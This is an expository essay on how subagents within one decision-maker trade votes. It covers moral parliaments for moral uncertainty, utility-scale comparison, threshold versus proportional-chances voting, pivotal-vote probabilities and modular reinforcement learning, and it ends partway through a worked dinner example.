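# Vote trading among the subagents of a single agent

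## One agent with several goals

Standard decision theory treats a decision-maker, whether a person, a firm or a machine, as a single agent with a single ranking of all possible outcomes, but many decision-makers don't fit this description well. A woman with two free weeks may want to spend them walking in the mountains and also want to save the money the trip would cost, but she can't do both. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all tried describing such a person as a small group, in which each of her goals belongs to a *subagent*, a component of the decision-maker with some influence over its decisions. A subagent's *weight* is the amount of influence it has, which is its share of the votes when the subagents decide by voting.

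Subagents that vote on more than one decision can trade votes. Suppose the same woman must also decide whether to enrol on a weekend language course, and that three subagents of equal weight make both decisions by majority. One cares about walking, one about learning and one about saving money. The walking subagent mildly opposes the course because it takes up weekends, and the learning subagent mildly opposes the trip because it interrupts study. The table shows what each subagent would gain or lose, on its own scale, compared with doing neither.

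| Subagent | Trip | Course | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Learning | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Saving | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If all three vote as they prefer, each proposal fails by two votes to one. But the walking subagent can promise to support the course if the learning subagent will support the trip, and then both proposals pass by two to one. In a *vote trade* like this, one subagent votes against its own preference on one issue in return for support on another. The idea comes from the study of legislatures, where it is usually called logrolling. In the definition given in *Vote trading in a legislative context*, at least two voters jointly plan to change their votes on at least two issues, and they take it that nobody else will change theirs. Casella and Macé, in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, distinguish logrolling from vote markets, in which voters exchange votes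 for something that works like money. Most subagents have no money, so trading votes for votes is the natural starting point here. Theorists are still working out how such trading behaves even among ordinary voters. Jones (2025), in *Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems*, models voters who care to differing degrees about two issues and must decide whether to offer a trade to an anonymous partner whose preferences they do not know. That kind of ignorance is harder to imagine among the subagents of a single agent than in a large assembly.

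### Why model a single agent this way

Much of the philosophical work starts from moral uncertainty, which is doubt about morality itself, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. This doubt may remain even when a person knows all the ordinary facts. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate it with Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in a view on which only human welfare counts, which implies that she should have the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. She gives the remaining 20% to a view that flatly prohibits eating pork.

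No dish is permissible on all four views. If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she eats the pie, although she is 60% sure this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Both methods ignore how much is at stake on each view. On the human-centred view, the choice only affects whether dinner is slightly nicer, while on the others it can involve the slaughter of an animal or a broken prohibition. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves compares the intuition that stakes matter with locking a bicycle. A thief may well not pass in the next hour, but locking the bicycle takes little effort and the loss would be large. Similarly, someone 90% sure that eating meat is permissible might still refrain because of the 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. Treating each moral theory as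 a subagent, weighted by the person's credence in it, gives minority views a way to influence the decisions that matter most on those views.

Some philosophers think moral uncertainty poses no problem to solve, because a person ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, whether or not she knows which theory that is. Greaves replies that this gives too little guidance to someone who has to act. The literature on moral parliaments assumes that there is some answer to what she ought to do given her credences.

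Incomplete preferences are another reason to model one agent as several subagents. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to a pizza with only one of them, but will not swap either topping for the other. No single scale of value reproduces this refusal, because any scale would rank one topping higher or rank them equally, and an agent that valued them equally would swap freely. Two subagents, one for each topping and each able to block a swap, do reproduce it.

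*A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling* (2025) represents a student who hesitates over a maths problem as a set of components, including "Threat-Avoidance" and "Goal-Pursuit", and derives the student's behaviour from the outcome of their debate. The model can therefore produce hesitation through the debate itself, whereas a single ranking would show only whether the student tried.

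Engineers divide an agent into subagents for a more practical reason, which is to make learning easier. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and learning gets harder as the number of situations it must distinguish grows. Simpkins and Isbell (2019, *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*) use the example of a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares that must find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner has to distinguish every combination of positions for the rabbit, food and wolf, which is 25³, or 15,625. If one module tracks the rabbit and food and another tracks the rabbit and wolf, each has to distinguish only 625 situations. There is some evidence that the division also improves behaviour. Dulberg and colleagues (2023, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*) simulated agents that had to keep several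 bodily variables in balance. Agents with one subagent per need coped better with changing environments than agents that pursued a single overall measure of success. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why people have so long described themselves as having several selves, though a simulation can show only that such a design would have been useful.

### Utility, and why the scales do not match

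The numbers in the table above are *utilities*, which measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, based on the gambles it would accept. For the walking subagent, we set the utility of its best outcome, the trip without the course, at 1 and that of its worst, the course without the trip, at 0. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of getting the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the subagent likes exactly as much. If it is indifferent between doing neither and a one-in-six chance of the best outcome, then doing neither has a utility of 1/6. If it takes a five-in-six chance to match doing both, then doing both has a utility of 5/6. An agent whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways will always choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

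The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 6 and subtracting 1 gives −1, 0, 4, 5, the figures in the table, and both scales describe the same preferences. In general, if *u* is a utility function for an agent, then so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The ratio between two differences is the same on every such scale. The trip therefore matters five times as much to the walking subagent as the course whichever scale is used, so the subagent would accept the course in exchange for any chance of the trip greater than one in five.

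There is no corresponding fact about two subagents. It is tempting to add up the last column of the table and announce that the trade produced a net gain of 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. But the saving subagent's scale is as arbitrary as the others. Multiply its figures by ten and the total becomes 4 + 4 − 20 = −12, although no subagent has changed its mind about any gamble. This is the comparison problem. For moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, accordingly assume neither a privileged zero point for any theory nor a common unit between theories. (They do assume that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, and acknowledge that some do not.)

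Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, illustrates the mismatch with someone who is unsure whether to care about the total or the average happiness in the world. She is considering an action that adds 5 units to the total and takes 2 from the average. She cannot decide from her probabilities for the two views alone, because a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness are different things. It is even harder to put a theory that absolutely forbids an act on the same scale as one that counts pleasures.

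The problem also occurs in working programs. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars, describes an early design in which each subagent reports how much reward it expects from each action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. Simpkins and Isbell tested a method of this kind on the rabbit, then multiplied the rewards of the wolf-avoiding module by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it. They scored the rabbit separately from either module's rewards: 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step survived without eating and 0 for meeting the wolf. After the change the rabbit settled at a lower score, although the grid, the wolf and the action each module would have chosen alone were the same as before. One toy world is little evidence of how much damage a mismatch does in general, but the sum's sensitivity to such a change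 follows from arithmetic.

Economists face the same problem when they compare one person's welfare with another's. Dividing an individual into subagents brings in the problems of group choice, though Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, notes that people commonly suppose the theory of individual choice to be much less troublesome. Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, adapted from Arrow's theorem on voting, that with three or more actions no rule for combining the modules' preferences can have five desirable properties at once. The rule would have to work for any set of modules, follow them when they all agree, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore changes in the scale of any one module's rewards, and let no module always have its way. Adding up rewards lacks the fourth property, because the result depends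 on each module's scale, as the rabbit example shows.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Recognising one requires no common scale, because it is enough to know the direction in which each subagent's utility moves. The trade over the trip and the course is not a Pareto improvement, because the saving subagent loses twice. If that subagent were removed and a tied vote left things as they are, the same trade would be a Pareto improvement, because the two remaining subagents would both go from 0 to 4.

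Even Pareto improvements for a whole group can be hard to find. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a single neural network as a set of weighted subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They combine the subagents by raising each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A subagent benefits if it expects more utility under the combined distribution than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, no combination of two subagents with different distributions can benefit one without harming the other. With three or more outcomes, some combinations benefit every member, although for some sets of subagents no choice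 of weights will produce one. It follows from their formula that a member can benefit only if the combined distribution is less spread out than its own, so part of what counts as benefit is just greater decisiveness.

The definition of a Pareto improvement also does not determine which change to choose when several are Pareto improvements on the present state but favour different subagents. Choosing between them requires another criterion.

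### How a divided agent differs from a legislature

The terms "vote" and "deal" come from politics, and in some respects they fit a single agent poorly. The parts of an agent share one body, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that the parts conflict but only the whole can act. A party that walks out of coalition talks can go into opposition, and a firm that rejects a contract can still run its own business, but a subagent that rejects a deal has no separate activity to return to. There may also be no fact about what would have happened without an agreement.

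The modeller also chooses the rules, whereas real parliaments inherit theirs. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the imaginary members believe, when they vote, that a lottery will decide the result, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon see through this deception. The modeller sets the agenda as well. Kira's subagents might vote on one dinner, on dinners in general or on every choice she will ever make. This matters a good deal for vote trading, since a subagent that votes on only one issue has no second issue on which to repay a favour.

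Finally, talk of an agent's parts may be only figurative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of theories bargaining with each other "only metaphorical", and a commenter on *Why Subagents?* who defends the committee picture concedes the same about the word "subagent". The rabbit's modules, by contrast, are separate pieces of program with separate rewards. People fall somewhere in between. They experience inner conflict, from which Plato argued, but IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* asks whether that experience shows that a person is more than one agent. A modeller who wants only a sensible verdict on Kira's dinner can leave that question open, but doing so is harder when the model is supposed to describe how a decision comes about, or when its result depends on one part holding another to a promise.

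### Five ways to settle the outcome

The models below differ in how the subagents' preferences determine what the agent does. In Bostrom's moral parliament, delegates for each moral theory trade votes and then cast them. Bargaining solutions select an outcome without a vote, based on what each subagent gains compared with having no deal. A weighted sum puts all the preferences on one scale, multiplies each by its subagent's weight and takes the option with the highest total, without any trading. Vote budgets give each subagent a limited number of votes for many decisions, so using more on one leaves fewer for the rest. With vetoes, the agent makes a change only if no subagent objects.

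## What a vote is worth under a threshold and under a lottery

To trade a vote sensibly, a subagent has to know what the vote is worth. That depends on both its preferences and the rule that turns votes into decisions. Two subagents with fixed preferences may have no reason to trade under one rule and a strong reason under another.

### Two bills under three rules

Suppose an agent has two subagents, I with 60 votes and II with 40, and must decide on two bills. Bill 1 is worth +4 to I and −1 to II. Bill 2 is worth −1 to I and +4 to II. A bill that fails is worth 0 to both. Each subagent has its own scale, so adding I's figures to II's would be meaningless. If both bills pass, each subagent gets 4 − 1 = 3.

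Under simple majority, I passes bill 1 and defeats bill 2 on its own. The payoffs are 4 for I and −1 for II. II would like to make a deal but has nothing to offer, because its 40 votes can neither pass nor block a bill, and I already has its best possible outcome.

If the *threshold* (the share of the votes a bill needs to pass) rises to two-thirds, a bill needs 67 votes. Subagent I can't pass bill 1 alone and subagent II can't pass bill 2 alone, so both bills fail and the payoffs are (0, 0). If each agrees to vote for the other's bill, both pass and the payoffs are (3, 3). Subagent II needs to contribute only 7 votes to bill 1, while subagent I must contribute 27 to bill 2. That doesn't mean subagent I gave up almost four times as much, because votes beyond the 67th change nothing and each subagent got the passage of a bill in return.

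The third rule is *proportional chances voting*, under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Without a trade, bill 1 has a 60% chance of passing and bill 2 a 40% chance. Subagent I can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2, and subagent II can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If they exchange 40 votes for 40, bill 1 has all 100 votes and is certain to pass, while bill 2 has 80 votes and an 80% chance. Subagent I can then expect 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, and subagent II can expect 3.2 − 1 = 2.2.

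| Rule | Without a trade | With a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | (4, −1) | No trade |
| Two-thirds threshold | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Proportional chances | (2, 1) | (3.2, 2.2) |

I does best under simple majority and II under the two-thirds threshold, so whoever chooses the rule partly decides the outcome.

Under the lottery, the subagents can trade in small amounts. Subagent I gains 4/100 from each extra vote for bill 1 and loses 1/100 for each vote it gives up on bill 2, so it would trade up to four votes on bill 2 for one on bill 1. Subagent II would trade up to four votes on bill 1 for one on bill 2. Forty for forty is therefore only one of many possible bargains. If II gives up all 40 of its votes on bill 1, it comes out ahead as long as it receives more than 10 votes on bill 2 in return, and I has 60 to give. The possible results run from (3.5, 1), where II is no better off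 than before, to (3, 3). The voting rule sets these limits but doesn't determine which bargain the subagents will reach within them.

### When blocs begin to trade

With two blocs and a threshold above one half, the blocs trade only when the larger one cannot pass its bill alone. If it can, it can also defeat whatever the smaller bloc wants, because the smaller bloc holds less than half the votes. Once the threshold exceeds the larger bloc's share, neither bloc can pass anything without the other, and their exact sizes stop mattering. Under the two-thirds rule, a split of 66 to 34 would produce the same payoffs as 60 to 40, while a split of 67 to 33 would produce the same payoffs as simple majority.

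Under simple majority, II is a *dummy*, which Macmillan's *The Banzhaf Model*, a textbook chapter on voting power, defines as a voter whose vote never makes a difference. Real institutions sometimes have dummies without their members noticing. John Banzhaf showed in 1965 that half of the six supervisors in Nassau County, New York, were dummies, although the county had given them votes roughly in proportion to the populations they represented. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) observe in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that even a faction with 49% of the votes may be unable to influence any decision.

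A higher threshold reliably protects small subagents only when there are two blocs. Suppose three subagents have 45, 35 and 20 votes. Under simple majority, any two of them can pass a bill, so the smallest is as useful an ally as the largest. Under a two-thirds threshold, the two larger subagents can pass a bill with 80 votes, but the smallest can't reach 67 with either of them alone. Its votes are also unnecessary when all three agree, so it is a dummy, and the others have no reason to trade for its votes. Under the lottery, it would still have a fifth of the chances, whatever the other two did.

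### The chance that a vote is pivotal

In the two-bill example, each subagent knows how the other will vote. A subagent that doesn't know must estimate the chance that its vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome given how the others vote. Macmillan's chapter describes a city in which 100,000 voters decide on a bond issue that needs a two-thirds majority, or 66,667 votes. A single yes vote changes the outcome only if exactly 66,666 of the other 99,999 voters vote yes.

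More generally, let there be *n* voters with one vote each and let a bill need *k* votes. A vote for the bill is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 voters support it. If each of them does so with probability *r*, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *r*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*).

The first term counts the ways of picking the *k* − 1 supporters from the other voters, and the remaining terms give the probability that those voters say yes and everyone else says no. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) formally sets out a standard model with independent voters, which we use here. The results for eleven voters are as follows.

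| Rule | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 votes needed | 0.246 | 0.026 |
| 9 of 11 votes needed | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| Proportional chances | 0.091 | 0.091 |

A higher threshold makes a vote less valuable when opinion is evenly divided and more valuable when most voters favour the bill, because a vote is more likely to be pivotal when expected support is close to the threshold. For a given *k*, the chance that a vote is pivotal is highest when *r* equals (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for a threshold of six votes and 0.8 for a threshold of nine.

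Under the lottery, a vote shifts the probability of passing by 1/*n*, here 1/11, however the others vote. The last row gives the size of that shift rather than a pivotal chance, but it enters the calculation of a vote's worth in the same way.

*What Do We Elect Committees For?* (2016) treats every voting rule as a function that takes the number of yes votes and returns the probability that the proposal passes. Under a threshold rule, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a vote is worth something only to a voter who might be the one to tip the result. Under a lottery with *n* voters, each yes vote raises the probability by 1/*n*. The total rise is 1 in both cases, so a voter who thought every possible number of yes votes among the others equally likely would put the average effect of its vote at 1/*n* under either rule. Kirsch derives this value for simple majority from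 the Shapley–Shubik measure, a model of voting in which every number of supporters has the same probability. A subagent therefore has no reason to value its vote differently under the two rules until it knows something about how the others lean.

Under a lottery, each extra vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning, which some theorists count against it. Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, compares majority rule with random dictatorship, in which one voter drawn by lot decides. If everyone is equally likely to vote either way, a vote under majority rule is decisive more often than 1/*n*, so on this measure the lottery gives voters less control than they could have. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count?*, prove that simple majority gives the highest average chance of a decisive vote when all combinations of votes are equally likely. Both results depend on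 evenly balanced opinion. In the table, the lottery gives a vote less influence than simple majority when *r* is 0.5 but more than three times as much when *r* is 0.8. A subagent whose views are usually unpopular has good reason to prefer the lottery.

These differences affect which trades are worth making. Suppose a subagent can sell its vote on an issue where six votes are enough and each other voter supports the bill with probability 0.8, and buy a vote on an issue where that probability is 0.5. The vote it sells is pivotal about one-ninth as often as the vote it buys, so as a first approximation the trade is worth making even if the stake on the issue it sells is eight times as large as the stake on the other. Under the lottery, the same trade would be a bad one because only the stakes matter.

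The model assumes that votes are independent, which Sher concedes is unrealistic because a single piece of news may sway many voters at once. Among subagents, the assumption can fail completely. If sixty delegates represent one moral theory and vote identically, treating them as sixty separate coin tosses would badly misjudge the chance of a close result. It makes more sense to treat them as a single bloc with sixty votes. Voters' beliefs also matter. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) lets voters act on how pivotal they think they are, which may differ from how pivotal they actually are. A modeller can therefore change what subagents will trade by changing what they believe about the rule, even by deceiving them.

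Jones points out that when voters know one another's preferences, the only rational trades under majority rule are those in which a vote changes the outcome. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise voting among moral theories, notes that every vote is valuable while a decision depends on one vote, but the price of all of them drops to zero as soon as one is traded. *Competitive equilibrium in markets for votes* (2017) identifies the same jump in payoffs as a major obstacle to a theory of vote trading, since votes have no value of their own and many voters may be pivotal at once. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) constructs an equilibrium for buying and selling votes on a single yes-or-no issue, in which any trade results in dictatorship.

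High thresholds also let few bills pass when nobody trades. If eleven voters are each equally likely to say yes or no, a bill that needs nine votes passes only 3.3% of the time, compared with half the time when it needs six. Kirsch proves that with *n* such voters and a threshold *q* above one half, the chance of passing is at most e^(−2(*q* − ½)²*n*). For a two-thirds threshold and 100 voters, this is less than 0.4%. He remarks that the Council of the European Union had this problem as the Union admitted more members. An agent with many subagents and a high threshold will therefore do almost nothing unless its subagents make deals or already mostly agree.

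### Proportional chances voting as a mechanism

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting for an imagined parliament of moral theories. Each member has one vote on each motion. Before voting, members may exchange votes across motions, propose new options and agree to support a compromise. Each option's share of the votes then becomes its chance of winning. Bostrom's earlier reason for introducing chance, reproduced in the *Polymath* discussion, was that it removes "the artificial 50% threshold", which otherwise gives a majority bloc absolute power.

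The method is mathematically close to drawing one ballot at random, which theorists call random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord resist that name because the drawn ballot may support a compromise that the voter accepted in negotiation. They expect the lottery to encourage such compromises, since even a small minority has some chance of winning and everyone else would like to reduce that chance.

This incentive to compromise is weaker than it first appears. Suppose subagent I has 60 votes and subagent II has 40. Each has a favourite option worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.8 to both. If each votes for its favourite, subagent I can expect 0.6 and subagent II can expect 0.4. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.8. But once subagent II has committed its votes to the compromise, subagent I does better by voting for its own favourite, which gives it 0.6 × 1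 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Subagent II would likewise gain by voting for its favourite if subagent I had committed to the compromise. So although the lottery makes both prefer the compromise, each has reason to vote for it only if doing so secures the other's vote.

Heitzig and Simmons get around this by putting the condition on the ballot. In their method, MaxParC, each voter rates each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means the voter will approve the option if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve it. The method works out who approves what, draws one ballot at random, and picks the most widely approved option among those that voter approves. A voter can thus support a compromise without the risk of being the only one who does.

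They tested this and nine other methods on more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. Satisfaction ran from 0%, if a voter's least favourite option won, to 100%, if its favourite did. It averaged about 67% under four majority-based methods, including plurality voting, 61% under MaxParC and 57% when the method simply drew a ballot. MaxParC produced about 60% as much randomness, measured by entropy, as drawing a ballot. The simulation suggests that a lottery without deals lowers average satisfaction and that conditional deals recover part of the loss. The size of the loss is less certain, because the assumed distribution of preferences affected most results more than the voters' behaviour did.

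The randomness of a lottery is awkward for a single agent. In the two-bill example, if the subagents don't trade and the agent makes a separate draw for each bill, there is a 24% chance that both fail, although both subagents would rather see both pass. After they exchange 40 votes for 40, bill 1 is certain to pass and only bill 2 is left to chance. Newberry and Ord would avoid the draw by having the delegates wrongly believe that it will happen. Heitzig and Simmons defend real lotteries mainly for everyday decisions, where the stakes are low and good and bad luck even out over time. They remark that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator, but that tossing one for each small decision would be better.

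An agent can avoid the lottery when it can divide the result, which it can't do when choosing whether to accept a job. Jones cites work by Samsonov, Solé-Ollé and Xefteris in which the number of votes determines how strong a reform will be, so the outcome no longer jumps at the pivotal vote. An agent allocating money or time could similarly carry out 60% of one plan and 40% of another. If half a plan is worth half as much to each subagent as the whole plan, the calculations are the same as for the lottery.

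Because every vote changes the odds under a lottery, it is also more vulnerable to threats. Suppose a bill is worth 50 to every voter except a group holding five votes out of a hundred. Under majority rule, the five votes are harmless, but under proportional chances, casting them against the bill lowers its expected value to every other voter by 2.5. The group could demand a lot in return for not doing so, even if it had no objection to the bill. In the *Polymath* discussion, a commenter observes that such threats would make other delegates desperate to buy the votes, whereas under a threshold they can be sure that a lone objector will do no damage.

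### When the action may fail

Passing a bill doesn't guarantee that the action it authorises will succeed. Suppose an adopted action succeeds with probability *s*, and that subagent I gains 4 from bill 1 only if the action succeeds, but loses 1 for certain if bill 2 passes. Under the two-thirds threshold, the trade is then worth an expected 4*s* − 1 to subagent I. It should refuse the trade if it thinks bill 1's action has less than a one-in-four chance of success, even though subagent II's votes are certain to get the bill passed.

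The lottery allows more trades, because the subagents can adjust the number of votes they exchange. Let *s* be 0.2, and suppose that II still loses 1 from bill 1 whether or not the action works. Passing bill 1 is now worth only 0.8 to subagent I, so it won't trade 40 votes for 40, but it will give 20 votes on bill 2 for II's 40 on bill 1. Subagent I's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.2, and II's rises from 1 to 1.4. Under the threshold, they could do something similar only by agreeing that subagent I will support bill 2 if a coin lands heads. This requires a source of randomness and a binding promise, and one participant in the *Polymath* discussion questions whether we can assume delegates have either.

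A failed action may also do harm. If subagent I would lose 2 from bill 1 when the action failed, the two-thirds trade would be worth 4*s* − 2(1 − *s*) − 1 to I, so I would gain from it only if *s* were above one half. If subagent II would lose 1 from bill 1 only when the action succeeded, a lower chance of success would reduce II's expected loss from supporting the bill, and II could accept less in return for its vote.

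These considerations give a general test. For each bill, let *p* be the chance that the vote is pivotal, *s* the chance that the action works, *u* what the subagent gains or loses if it does, and *c* any cost the subagent bears if it fails. The expected value of a vote for the bill is then

*p* × [*s* × *u* − (1 − *s*) × *c*].

A subagent should trade when the vote it buys is worth more to it than the vote it sells. Under the lottery, the probability *p* that a vote decides the outcome is 1/*n* for both votes, so it cancels out of a one-for-one trade. Under a threshold, *p* often matters more than the stakes.

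Jones's model contains a version of this test without the chance of failure. Voters in the model don't know their partners' preferences, so they may buy a vote that would have gone their way anyway. The value of the vote bought is therefore the stake, times the chance that the partner disagrees, times the chance that switching the partner's vote changes the outcome. The same calculation applies to the vote sold.

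In one of Jones's examples, only 30% of voters support the first issue and half support the second. By this test, a voter who values the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.4 gains from trading in either direction, because buying a vote on an issue and selling one have different chances of changing the result. With eleven voters and a partner who opposes the first issue, his formula gives a 17% chance that an extra vote in favour will make it pass, but only a 7% chance that giving up the voter's own vote will make it fail, since it will probably fail anyway. A voter who values the issues at −0.9 and 0.4 faces these chances in reverse and should make neither trade.

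These complications don't arise under the lottery. A commenter in the *Polymath* discussion argues that if every vote has the same effect, a delegate should trade away its votes on every issue except the one it cares about most, in exchange for more votes on that one. The commenter admits to not having worked out the mathematics. The argument also requires other subagents willing to trade, and these run out, as in the two-bill example once II has traded away its fortieth vote on bill 1. But the lottery itself gives a subagent that cares about only one issue no reason to stop acquiring votes on it, because the twentieth vote is worth as much as the first.

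The test also assumes that the value of one bill doesn't depend on whether another passes. Another commenter in the same discussion imagines one bill that declares cows to be people and a second that bans eating people. A delegate who wants to eat beef but not humans will support the second bill if the first fails and oppose it if the first passes. The delegate's stake in the second bill therefore depends on the first, so it can judge a trade only by comparing combinations of bills.

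## Delegates who trade votes in a moral parliament

The moral parliament is the best-known model in which the parts of one person trade votes. Bostrom outlined it in 2009, based on joint work with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord developed it more fully in 2021. The members of this imaginary parliament are *delegates*, subagents that each represent one moral theory. Each theory that a person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate over decisions and then vote, and the person should do whatever the parliament decides. A parliament of 100 has one delegate for each percentage point of credence, and a larger one can represent fractions of a percent.

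### What the parliament offers

Bostrom gives the example of someone who has 90% credence in moral egoism, the view that she should pursue only her own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that she should maximize total happiness in the world. If she followed the theory she found most likely, she would live entirely for herself, even if her credence in utilitarianism rose to 49%. In the parliament, the ten utilitarian delegates can give up influence on matters they care little about in return for more influence on the matter they care about most. Bostrom suggests that she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly.

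He gives no figures, but such a trade is easy to construct. Suppose the parliament uses proportional chances voting and has ten decisions to make, one about donating and nine about everyday matters. The utilitarians give the egoists their ten votes on each everyday decision and receive 90 votes on the donation. This makes the donation certain, along with the selfish option on everything else. The egoists' chance of getting their way rises by ten percentage points on each everyday decision and falls by 90 on the donation. They benefit overall if the donation matters less to them than the average everyday decision, and the utilitarians benefit if it matters more to them. Each condition involves comparing decisions only within one theory, so the trade requires no common scale between theories.

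A moral parliament also avoids a problem with deciding what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, divides this credence equally among ten versions of it, and puts the remaining 10% in egoism. Egoism is then her most probable single theory, and following it could lead her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. In a parliament of 100 delegates, each version of utilitarianism has nine delegates, and they all vote together whenever their versions agree, so it makes no difference whether utilitarianism counts as one theory or ten.

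Another advantage is that a theory cannot take control just by assigning extremely high stakes to everything. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If someone weighted the stakes on each theory by her credence in it and added them up, this theory might determine most of what she does even if she thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, it has only as many delegates as her credence warrants, and they cannot reuse votes from one decision on another. Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than a weighted sum at finding compromises, and that most people would find it easier to imagine what their delegates would agree on than to calculate an expected value across moral theories.

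### Bargaining as if by lottery

Vote trading fails if the delegates know that the option with the most votes wins, because a majority of ninety egoists can then carry every decision and has no reason to negotiate. Bostrom, like Newberry and Ord, therefore has the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that proportional chances voting, a lottery weighted by votes, will decide the result. The person then skips the lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

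The delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the vote is meant to preserve the lottery's check on majority power and its incentive to compromise, while actually counting the votes avoids the drawbacks of randomising. Newberry and Ord concede that a lottery that looks fair in advance would be less appealing after it selected an option that nearly every delegate opposed.

The device is best at producing compromise. Suppose that the parliament in Bostrom's example votes once, on how the person should live. A wholly selfish life is worth 1 to the egoists and 0 to the utilitarians, and a wholly altruistic life is worth 0 to the egoists and 1 to the utilitarians. If each side votes for its favourite, the egoists expect 0.9 from the lottery and the utilitarians expect 0.1. Both would do better with a mostly selfish life that includes regular donations, which is worth 0.95 to the egoists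 and 0.4 to the utilitarians. If they make a binding agreement to vote for it, it gets all 100 votes, so it is certain to win under either the lottery or the real count. If the egoists had known about the count, they would have insisted on the wholly selfish life.

The same reasoning applies to a minority of any size. If a minority has a share *w* of the votes, the majority expects 1 − *w* from the lottery and will accept any compromise it values at more than that. A theory with 1% of the delegates can therefore obtain a concession if the majority loses less than 1% of the difference between its best and worst outcomes.

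Basing moral decisions on a deception is less odd than it may seem, because the delegates are imaginary and the person only has to work out what they would agree to if they held a certain belief. Newberry and Ord point out that she could use the same freedom to remove other defects of voting. For example, most voting systems give voters some reason to misrepresent their preferences, but she can stipulate that her delegates don't know this. One participant in the *Polymath* discussion expected rational delegates to exaggerate every preference to get better terms. Another replied that the modeller could require them to reveal their true preferences, and saw no disadvantage in this.

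### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira's choice between the pie, the linguine and the curry. Based on her credences, 40 delegates represent the human-centred view, 30 represent the view that counts pigs but not clams, 10 represent the view that counts all animals and 20 represent the view that prohibits pork. More delegates rank the pie first than any other dish, but Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry.

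Their argument depends on what the delegates most want to avoid. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie. Only the ten who count all animals object as strongly to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few would choose it first. Because any option with votes might win the supposed lottery, the sixty have reason to bargain votes away from the pie, and the ten have reason to bargain votes away from the linguine. That leaves the curry, which everyone can tolerate. Newberry and Ord present this assessment as reasonable but acknowledge that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict.

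The linguine can win if we fill in some of that detail. Suppose this dinner is the parliament's only decision. Newberry and Ord specify that Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, so let the human-centred delegates value the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.5 and the curry at 0. The delegates who prohibit pork have no preference between the other two dishes, so suppose they start out supporting the curry. The pie then has 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 30, and the human-centred delegates expect a value of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

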